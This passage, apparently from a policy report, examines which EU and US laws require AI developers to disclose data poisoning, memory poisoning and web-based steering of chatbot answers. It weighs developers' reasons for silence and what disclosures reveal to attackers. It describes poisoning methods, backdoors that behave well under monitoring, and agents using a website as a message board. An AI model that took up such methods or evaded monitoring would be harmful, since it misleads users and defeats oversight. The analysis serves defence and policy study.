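The five-day deadline matters most for poisoning, because a breach can qualify before anyone has been hurt. The hacker who altered the tuning data committed a breach, though the developer would have to judge whether 300 examples about water filters made it serious. The public comments involved no breach. Any report would go to the AI Office and perhaps to national authorities, and the developer would not have to tell users or publish anything. It is still unclear how strictly the AI Office will interpret these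 terms. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and the July amendment expanded its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### The Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. Only Google Search and Bing were in the category before, so assistants such as Claude remained outside it. OpenAI must comply with the extra duties within four months of notification, which means "by January 2027" according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

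One of those duties, in Article 34, comes close to describing output steering. Designated services must assess the systemic risks they create, including risks to elections, public health and consumer protection. As part of that assessment, they must analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service", such as "inauthentic use or automated exploitation", affects those risks. The manipulation need not have succeeded, so OpenAI would have reason to consider Halvern's fake laboratory reports, which bear on health and consumer protection, even if ChatGPT had never fetched them.

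OpenAI could object that Halvern never used ChatGPT and only published web pages, but that objection seems weak for a search engine, since people who game search rankings also work mostly on their own sites. It is less clear whether the duty covers training data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the user figure behind the designation counts people who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function may still qualify as a "related system", which the assessment must also cover, and that the assessment lets regulators examine the model from its training data to its choice of sources. If the Commission agrees, the duty would cover pretraining and tuning data. PPC Land notes that the boundary between the assistant, its search and its memory features is not fixed.

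A risk assessment also differs from an incident report. According to Slaughter and May (2026), OpenAI must complete a risk assessment every year and before it deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. OpenAI could comply without naming any campaign, by describing retrieval manipulation as a general problem and explaining its spam filters. The Commission can ask for the supporting documents, which OpenAI must keep for three years, and it penalises poor assessments. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products properly, about two years after designating it.

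Article 42 requires the service to publish the assessment within three months of receiving that year's independent audit. The first services, designated in April 2023, published theirs in November 2024. At that pace, ChatGPT's would appear in spring 2028. OpenAI may remove passages that would expose confidential information or create significant vulnerabilities in its service, but it must send the full version to the Commission and the Irish regulator with its reasons for the removals. A company would want to remove an account of which planted pages got past its filters.

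Researchers may learn more, and sooner. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risk, and that others can collect publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface. A team could ask how often ChatGPT had fetched pages from Pravda domains. But early experience with data requests is discouraging. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land, and the applicants withdrew six.

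Reddit received its own designation the same day, so the same duty applies to one of the places where people plant material. The r/poisonAI jokes and any fake Halvern reviews on Reddit could count as "inauthentic use" of that service. Reddit can see which accounts posted them, and OpenAI can see whether ChatGPT retrieved them, but the companies assess their risks separately and don't have to connect this information.

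### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, has the shortest deadlines of the European laws. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, although most of its other rules do not apply until December 2027. A manufacturer must report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product and any severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due one month after the fuller notification.

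The reports go to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them what they can do to protect themselves. None of the other laws discussed here requires a developer to warn users that an outsider has changed the answers they receive.

Whether an assistant counts as a product depends partly on how people use it. The Act covers software and the remote processing it needs to work, so an assistant's phone or desktop app probably qualifies, along with the servers behind it. A service that people use only through a web browser may well fall outside the Act. The definition therefore seems to allow an odd result, where people who use an assistant's app have a right to a warning but people who use its website do not.

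Memory poisoning fits the Act best of the types of steering. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A link that can write instructions into an assistant's memory without the user realizing it is arguably a vulnerability, and a saved Halvern entry is evidence that somebody used it. A developer that found such an entry in its app's logs today could have to report it within 24 hours. Without a saved entry, the links Microsoft counted would probably not be enough evidence. A developer might also argue that a water filter company is an overeager advertiser rather than a malicious actor.

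Fake laboratory reports are a worse fit. When an assistant finds a false page through search and relies on it, the software has worked as designed, and nobody would ordinarily call false information on the web a flaw in the product. A page containing hidden commands is closer to a conventional exploit.

Poisoned training data is more likely to qualify as the second kind of event, a severe incident. An incident counts as severe if it is "capable of negatively affecting" the product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions, even if it does no actual damage. The Act's preamble gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to send out updates. A hacker who adds a hidden behaviour to a model before its next release has done something similar. The tuning data break-in could therefore require a report as soon as the developer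 discovers it, before anyone tests the model's answers. The argument is much weaker for Halvern's public comments, because the developer's own crawler collected them from sites where anyone may post.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

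The definition has four parts, and a poisoned training set fails most of them:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, if it results in death or bodily injury. Poisoned data does change the weights. But the developer ran the training itself, so it is doubtful that the modification was unauthorised, and someone would also have to be hurt.
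- Harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a short list of dangers such as help with biological weapons. Water filters are not on the list.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. A model that recommends Halvern is still under its developer's control.
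- A model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last part is the only one that requires no injury or damage. It could cover a backdoor that made a model behave well under monitoring and then help with a cyberattack when given a secret phrase. The law leaves open whether such a model "uses deceptive techniques" or simply does what an outsider trained it to do. SB 53 does not require a report for propaganda or product promotion, however many of a model's answers they change.

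New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a reportable incident more broadly than California's law does. It included a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer that found a dangerous backdoor in a finished model could have had to report the failure of its data filters before anyone triggered the backdoor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought the definition close to California's, so the test above gives much the same result under both laws. Developers must report within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

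Neither state releases individual reports to the public. California exempts them from its public records law and, starting in 2027, will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. New York's office will also issue annual reports. Almost no poisoning case will meet either state's definition, so these summaries are unlikely to contain much about poisoning.

### US securities rules and the bills before Congress

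A company with publicly traded shares may have to tell investors. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, it must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company files the disclosure on Form 8-K, which is public, but the US attorney general can delay it to protect national security or public safety.

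The SEC defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The hacked tuning data meets this definition, but the public comments almost certainly don't. Companies only have to report material incidents, and most that meet the definition aren't material. Alphabet's investors would hardly care about a few hundred examples promoting a water filter in Gemini's tuning data, but they might if a hacker had forced the company to withdraw the model and train it again. Private companies don't have this reporting duty.

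Companies list the risks they face in their annual reports, and describing a risk as something that "could" happen when it already has can mislead investors. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook on this theory, because the company had presented misuse of its users' data as hypothetical after learning that Cambridge Analytica had misused it. An AI developer could face a similar claim if its annual report describes data poisoning as only a possibility when the developer has already confirmed a serious case. This gives the developer a reason to revise the warning, but not necessarily to describe the attack.

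In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Because the evaluations would examine what a model can do, they might uncover a dangerous backdoor but would probably miss a slight preference for one brand of filter. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might come across a developer's poisoning findings before the developer had reported them. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so passing one would not remove the duties in California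 and New York.

### Duties on people paid to steer chatbots

The most direct legal disclosure so far of an attempt to steer model outputs has come from a company paid to do the steering. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department. They must register within ten days of becoming agents and before they start work, describe what they will do, and file a copy of any written contract. The department publishes the filings online.

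Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025 for work on behalf of Israel. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that the contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of that year. It mostly covered videos and other social media content for young Americans. It also included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to the filing as quoted by Responsible Statecraft.

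The firm then built a network of websites with names such as Fact Signal and Paxpoint. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how the firm's partner, Market Brew, built an imitation AI platform and tested whether the platform drew on the sites. Parscale confirmed the aim to the Washington Examiner (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*). He argued that the firm was correcting false claims, and that nobody had "uncovered" anything because its filings already disclosed the work.

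He is right about the 2025 contract, but the later filings are much less informative. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement listing payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total. Where the official form calls for a full description of "the nature and method of performance" of the agreement, the firm wrote "Monthly fee for services". Elsewhere it described strategic communications, planning and media services for a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. The filing doesn't mention chatbots or language models, so a reader who started with it would have to go back to the 2025 documents to learn about them.

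Piro, a New York company also working for Israel, registered in June 2026 without mentioning AI. Its filing, on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) and accompanying forms, describes a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot" that is mostly video production. In August, a website for a "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" began publishing reports about Israel, with more than 100 appearing in under two weeks. A small notice on the site names Piro and the Israeli government's advertising agency. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) connects the site to a service that Piro advertises as "AI Story Optimization". Piro's co-founder told Politico that the work puts accurate, sourced facts into the public record. The evidence of a plan to influence chatbots is good but circumstantial, and it comes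 from the company's marketing, not its legal disclosure.

On the evidence ladder, a filing like the one from 2025 is about the strongest possible evidence of an attempt, since the operator has described its intention to the government. It doesn't show whether chatbots took in the material or whether it affected their answers. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites, while Responsible Statecraft reports that an investigation by Drop Site found several chatbots drawing on them. Developers could resolve this quickly by checking their search logs and training data for the pages. FARA agents must file copies of the material they distribute within 48 hours, which gives developers a free and regularly updated list of pages to look for. The U.S. Department of Justice's public index lists 16 such filings by Clock Tower X in July 2026 alone. No law requires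 developers to run this check or publish the results.

FARA also requires a label on the material. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* lists nine brands whose websites disclose in the footer that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. These disclosures make it debatable whether the campaign is covert, and so whether it counts as steering. But as with Halvern's "ten best" list, someone who reads only the assistant's answer may never see the label, because software that extracts the main text of a page commonly discards the footer. A developer that kept such labels attached to the text could tell users who paid for a source without first proving that the source had changed the answer.

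The law has other limits. It covers only agents acting within the United States, so the company in Crimea behind the Pravda network does not have to file. It also does not cover Halvern, which has no foreign government as a client. And a Justice Department memorandum of February 2025 restricted criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which gives agents less reason to describe chatbot work in detail.

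### The laws compared

In the table, "break-in" means the hacked tuning data and "public posting" means Halvern's comments and web pages.

| Law | Does it reach poisoning or steering? | Level of the ladder | Who is told | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, by name, but as a duty to prevent and respond | Attempt | Nobody, unless a serious incident follows | Security rules apply from December 2027 |
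| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Only through serious incidents | Harm; possibly intake after a break-in | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Digital Services Act | Yes for search; arguable for training data and memory | Attempt, assessed as a general risk | Commission and Irish regulator; later the public | Yearly, and before critical new functions |
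| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably for memory poisoning and break-ins in an app; doubtful for public posting | Intake | National emergency team, ENISA and affected users | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Almost never | Harm; changed behaviour for some catastrophic backdoors | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Almost never | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
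| SEC incident rule | Break-ins only, if material | Any level that matters to investors | Investors and the public | 4 business days after finding it material |
| Federal bills | Through evaluations, if enacted | Mostly dangerous effects | A new Commerce Department regulator | Not law |
| FARA | Yes, for agents of foreign governments working in the US | Attempt | Justice Department and the public | Before work starts, and within 10 days |

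Only the SEC rule and FARA promptly make individual cases public. The SEC rule covers only break-ins that matter to investors, and FARA depends on what the steering party chooses to write. The DSA also produces a public document, but it comes late, may be redacted and may not name any campaigns. The Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released second report* (2026) describes an annual EU survey of recurring systemic risks across the designated services, which is also public but broader still. Reports under the AI Act stay with the authorities, as do individual reports in California and New York. The Cyber Resilience Act falls in between, because a warning sent to every affected user of a popular app will soon become public.

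The confidentiality rules in these laws mainly bind the officials who receive the reports. A developer that has told the AI Office about Halvern can generally still tell its users. A developer whose case falls below every reporting threshold can still publish it.

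## Weighing the reasons to stay silent

Few laws require a report, so a developer that finds a campaign like Halvern's can usually keep it to itself. It may worry that users will lose trust in the assistant, that somebody will sue, that a proper investigation will cost too much, that publicity will help a campaign that had failed, or that rivals who say nothing will look safer. Only some of these worries give the public a reason to prefer silence too.

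### Lost trust

There seems to be no study of how many users leave an assistant after its developer admits to a poisoning. The nearest evidence comes from share prices after companies announce cyberattacks. Arcuri, Brogi and Gandolfi, in *How does cyber crime affect firms?*, found substantial falls after announcements made between 1995 and 2015. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found a short-lived fall and linked it to a burst of investor attention visible in Google searches. These results give only a rough idea of how disclosure could hurt an AI developer, because they concern investors rather than users, and attacks such as data theft rather than false answers from a model.

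Such studies also rely mostly on attacks that companies chose to announce. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne suspected that companies were hiding the worst attacks. They looked at attacks on publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2015, and compared those that the company announced with those that it hid until outsiders, such as customers or the hackers, exposed them. The company's share price fell by an average of 0.72% over the following month when it announced the attack itself, and by 3.56% when outsiders exposed it.

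The hidden attacks were also more severe, so the larger fall that followed them doesn't prove that disclosure limits losses. They scored worse on the companies' own damage estimates and on an index based on the type of data, the number of records stolen and the source of the breach. Some of the larger fall may be a penalty for concealment, but a company that disclosed a severe attack could not have counted on losing only 0.72%.

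Amir and his colleagues used the gap between the two groups to estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. The figure is approximate because it comes from a model of managers' behaviour. If it is even roughly right, it suggests that developers are unlikely to disclose poisoning, because users seldom suspect it.

xAI's statement about its chatbot Grok in May 2025 fits the same pattern. Grok had begun inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, and users of the social network X were posting examples. About a day later, xAI announced that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions in future and to stop employees from changing them without review. It did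 not name the person responsible. This was not output steering as defined here, because the change came from inside the company. But it shows how quickly a developer can explain altered answers once the public has noticed them.

If a developer discloses that a campaign to steer its model succeeded, people will trust the developer less, and most of that loss is warranted. Someone who learns that an assistant recommended a filter that leaves lead in the water should rely less on the assistant for that kind of advice. Staying silent to preserve trust would therefore mainly benefit the developer. The concern is stronger when an attempt had no effect, because a vague announcement could make people doubt answers that were fine. The developer could avoid much of that damage by stating how far the attempt got.

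### Lawsuits and the cost of investigating

Companies that hide a cyberattack most often argue that it was too minor to matter. Amir and his colleagues think the real reason is probably fear of litigation, because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Yet companies in high-tech industries, which the team used as a stand-in for high litigation risk, were more likely to disclose than others. The team reasons that a high risk of litigation also makes concealment more expensive. Lawyers could therefore advise a developer to disclose or stay silent, depending on how likely the campaign is to become public.

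In the Halvern case, a family that drank contaminated water might sue the developer, and the developer's own report could be their best evidence. Silence would save the developer money by keeping the family from learning that they had a claim. The public gains nothing from that, but it has an interest in developers continuing to look for poisoning, and a developer that expects a lawsuit over every finding may look less.

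The cost of investigating is a better reason, but that cost depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer could test whether Halvern's fake laboratory reports affect its search answers by running 200 questions about water filters, 20 times each with the reports and 20 times each without them. That makes 8,000 answers, which is very few for a company that answers millions of questions a day. Testing an effect on pretraining is far more expensive, and it takes up time that engineers could spend improving the data filters, which might well help users more.

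That can justify skipping a test, but not hiding what the developer has already found. The developer can describe the attempt in a report and mark its effect as "not tested".

### Publicity for a campaign that failed

Silence can serve the public as well as the developer. If nobody saw the Pravda network's story about a captured village, a developer that publicly debunked it would give the story its first real audience. Press coverage might also help the contractor behind a campaign, who could show it to a client as proof of influence.

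Developers do not seem to worry much about publicizing an attempt when its failure reflects well on them. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI described how a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT had refused. OpenAI's account gave the failed request worldwide publicity, but it also gave readers useful information about a much larger operation.

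A developer can usually reduce the risk of spreading false claims by leaving details out of its disclosure. It could report that it blocked 10,000 pages about the war in Ukraine from one network without repeating what the pages claimed. If even the network's name would attract readers, the developer could give it only to people who can act on it. A small, failed prank may not be worth announcing. The argument for silence is much weaker when a campaign did change the assistant's answers, because the assistant has already repeated the false claim to users.

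### Rivals who say nothing

A developer that discloses takes on all the risks above, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors, who learn what to look for without admitting anything. In an example with invented numbers, two developers have each found part of the same campaign. Disclosing costs a developer 10 in bad publicity and legal fees and saves the other 15 in investigation and repairs.

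| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A gains 5, B gains 5 | A loses 10, B gains 15 |
| A stays silent | A gains 15, B loses 10 | Both get 0 |

If B discloses, A gets 15 by staying silent and 5 by disclosing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 10 by disclosing. A is 10 better off staying silent in either case, and so is B. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would have gained 5 if both had disclosed, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

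The problem doesn't depend on bad publicity. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, built a model in which sharing has no direct cost at all, and the firms still refuse to share. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and what portion of the results to pass on. One of their formulas for the chance of a breach is:

P = 1 / ((x + 1) × (y + 1))

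Here x is a firm's own spending, and y is the part of the other firm's spending that benefits the first firm through sharing. Suppose a breach costs 100. A firm on its own does best by spending 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach and an expected cost of 9 + 10 = 19. If both firms share three-quarters of their results, each needs to spend only 4 and faces a 5% chance of a breach, so its expected cost falls to 4 + 5 = 9.

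If one firm stops sharing but keeps receiving, its partner gets no help and goes back up to spending 9. The firm that stopped sharing benefits from three-quarters of that spending and can cut its own to about 2.6. Its expected cost drops from 9 to about 6.2, while its partner's rises to 19. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms will share nothing if they can choose. They also note that a firm has a further reason to keep quiet if it gains customers when its rival suffers a breach, though their model leaves this out.

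One proposed remedy is to charge each member of a sharing group for the losses that other members suffer, and to pay it a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then care about everyone's losses as much as its own. This would be hard to apply to poisoning, because someone would have to estimate the monetary damage done by a slightly biased recommendation.

### What would change the result

A legal duty to disclose makes silence unprofitable if the expected fine exceeds what a developer gains by staying silent. In the example above, that gain is 10, so if regulators catch only one silent developer in five, the fine has to exceed 50. A duty to report poisoning would need either large fines or inspections of developers' records, since outsiders would rarely discover a breach on their own.

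Some evidence suggests that clear disclosure duties affect how managers behave. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers whom state law clearly required to report cyberattacks were less likely to trade on the news before disclosing it. Managers with more discretion tended to trade on what they were withholding. This finding concerns insider trading and doesn't prove that a duty leads companies to disclose more attacks. Evidence also comes from US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings.

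A developer loses less by disclosing privately. If each developer loses 3 by disclosing instead of 10, both gain 12 when both disclose, but each is still 3 better off staying silent. Confidentiality is enough only if the developer also benefits from its own disclosure. For example, a web host that learned about Halvern's fake reports might remove them, which would help the developer that disclosed them even if no rival replied. If that help were worth more than 3, the developer would disclose whether or not its rival did.

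Confidential reporting also works only if the recipient keeps the reports confidential. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts that the software company NGSS broke with CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, in 2003, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's reports to third parties, including potential competitors.

Under reciprocity, a developer receives findings only as long as it shares its own. If the two developers in the table face a new campaign every few months, one that stays silent gains an extra 10 the first time. If its rival then stops disclosing, it loses 5 in every later round, and by the third of those rounds it has lost more than it gained. But the rival can respond only if it notices the silence, and it may not be able to tell a developer that is hiding a campaign from one that never found it.

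Gal-Or and Ghose are more hopeful than Gordon and colleagues about voluntary sharing. In their model, firms that share security information make customers more confident in the whole industry's products, and the extra demand can outweigh the losses from leaks. Sharing by one firm then encourages the other to share more, and both share more when one commits first than when they decide at the same time. The benefits are greater for larger firms and for closely substitutable products, which describes the main AI assistants fairly well. However, part of the firms' gain comes from weaker price competition, and they still share less than would be best for society.

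The hopeful result can also reverse if news of poisoning makes people more wary of all assistants, because demand then falls. It isn't clear whether customers would react this way. A developer that wants others to disclose could still try going first, perhaps by disclosing a poisoning campaign whose effect it has tested and found to be small.

The payoff table does not include users. If A tells B privately, B saves its 15 and the dilemma between the two companies is solved, but the people who received the false answers still haven't been told. The models therefore support sharing among developers much more directly than they support telling the public.

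### What companies tell investors

Securities filings can show whether companies mention harms to other people. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and human coders checked samples. For the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after the incident, the team checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk in either period.

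In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident. Companies had disclosed it for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the information people rely on. The gap remained in comparisons of incidents at the same company. Alphabet's filings before the incidents had covered 66% of system failures and no harms to society.

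Campaigns to steer models could fall on either side of this division. A company might list poisoned training data in its filings as a security weakness that could hurt its business, but never mention readers who come away with false beliefs about a war. Even the successful matches were often vague. In its annual report of January 2026, Meta warned about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", which covers many possible events without confirming any. Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%.

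These figures do not show that anyone broke the law, because companies only have to tell investors about material risks. The sample also covers only incidents that had already become public, and it excludes private companies, although OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. General disclosure has improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type was missing falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Still, the findings suggest that companies mostly disclose harms that may cost them money, and that those that warn about a type of risk rarely admit that it has happened.

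### What developers do publicise

Developers have been far more forthcoming about rivals copying their models through adversarial distillation. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo on 12 February 2026 accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other American laboratories. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees using disguised methods to get round its defences.

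Eleven days later, Anthropic published a much more detailed account of three Chinese companies. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also explained that it had identified the companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies that had seen the same operators. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

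Anthropic also made a political argument in its post. It said that distillation made Chinese progress look independent of American technology, and so made export controls on advanced chips look less effective than they were. It called for a coordinated response that included policymakers. Google was more reserved. It documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming anyone, according to a June 2026 paper on distillation from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By the time of that paper, the White House had described the campaigns in a memorandum as deliberate and industrial in scale, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to punish them.

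On 8 September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, along with the three companies that Anthropic had already accused. The agencies listed which versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each company had targeted, in some cases since late 2024. They advised developers to improve detection, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that developers would do this without telling the account holder, so a legitimate heavy user might unknowingly get worse answers.

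The agencies said the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence of this in the advisory. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described how outsiders had got its models to reveal reasoning that the company normally hides from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw the activity on 1 July. It counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster"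 of the activity on people working for Moonshot. It published no evidence for this and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. It fixed the flaw, said that other companies' models had the same one, and shared information with the Frontier Model Forum.

### Why distillation and not poisoning?

One explanation is that developers speak up when they are the victims and want the government's help. Distillation fits this well because the developer loses a commercial advantage to a foreign competitor, and disclosing it suggests that the developer's model is good enough to copy. OpenAI took its complaint directly to lawmakers, and Anthropic tied its evidence to a policy it already supported. But a developer that reported poisoning would be admitting to users that it had let bad material into its product.

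The rival explanation is that distillation is easier to prove, because it happens through accounts on the developer's own service, where the developer can see the prompts, payment details, network addresses and pattern of use. Planted pages in pretraining data are much harder to find, which probably explains much of developers' silence about them.

Difficulty of proof explains less of developers' silence about live search and memory, where they can check their own records. They also published some claims about distillation without proving them to a high standard. OpenAI, for example, named Moonshot without showing why. Nobody has established how much distillation improved the Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security explains that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers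 face the same difficulty in proving the effect of poisoned pretraining data, yet it did not stop them from publishing accusations about distillation.

OpenAI regularly publishes threat reports, but they cover users who misuse ChatGPT to deceive other people rather than attempts to poison or steer its models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote criticism of the United States. OpenAI was hardly the main victim. The evidence was easy to obtain because the users typed their plans into ChatGPT, and the reports show the company catching wrongdoers. Either the easy access to evidence or the favorable publicity could explain why OpenAI disclosed these cases.

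A better test is a case where the evidence is easy to find but makes the developer look bad. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks after its own agents used the site as a message board. This is only weak evidence that companies publish what suits them, because OpenAI also waited about nine weeks after stopping the distillation campaign before it published anything. A delay of some weeks may be normal for the company.

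Developers usually keep quiet about attempts to steer their models, and Microsoft's report on memory prompts is the clearest exception. The attempts were easy to prove from links in emails, and because they targeted several companies' assistants, the report was less embarrassing than an admission about Copilot alone would have been. Microsoft also sells email security, so it had a commercial reason to show that it could find such links. But it did not name any of the 31 companies responsible, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI named the rivals they accused of distillation.

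Developers have had chances to answer questions about propaganda in their own products. In 2024 NewsGuard put 570 prompts to ten chatbots, and 181 of the answers (32%) repeated false Russian narratives, 29 of them with a disclaimer. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights conduct, reports in *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* that it invited all ten companies to respond and none did. The ten included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Companies ignore such requests for many reasons, and NewsGuard's prompts may have overstated the problem for ordinary users. But the companies could have said so, and each could have rerun the prompts on its own chatbot in an afternoon.

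Publishing how often an assistant fetched Pravda pages, and how often it relied on them, would help to separate the two explanations. No large developer appears to have done this. Difficulty of proof would be a poor reason to withhold these figures, because users are the people who would be misled.

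## Judging what attackers learn from a disclosure

If a developer published how often its assistant fetched Pravda pages, the people who run the Pravda network could read the figures too. A careless report could help them run a more effective campaign next time, which is a better reason for silence than fear of lawsuits. But a report on a campaign contains several kinds of information, and some are far more useful to an attacker than others.

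### What a report can give away

Suppose the developer publishes everything it knows about Halvern's campaign. Halvern, or a company thinking of copying it, could learn:

- that the method exists, meaning that a company can plant comments and fake test results for assistants to pick up
- that it worked, and the assistant recommended Halvern more often as a result
- how the developer detected it, for example by noticing that forty new accounts had posted the same sentence
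- what the developer missed, such as comments in Spanish
- that the developer knows who the operator is

The table ranks these by likely value to an attacker, most valuable first. The order is a judgement and could change from case to case.

| What the report reveals | Value to attackers | Value to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer missed | Highest, because it shows where to put the next batch | Third: other developers may have the same gap |
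| How the developer detected the campaign | Second: operators can avoid the check | Highest, because others can run the same check |
| That the campaign worked | Third overall, but much higher for training data than for live search | Fourth for other developers, but the most important fact for affected users |
| That the developer knows the operator | Fourth: the operator may change its accounts and addresses | Second: others can look for the same operator's material |
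| That the method exists | Lowest, unless the method is new | Lowest, unless the method is new |

A developer would rarely announce a gap it hadn't closed, but it can reveal one by accident. If Halvern has 40 domains and the developer lists 30 of them, Halvern can see which 10 it can still use.

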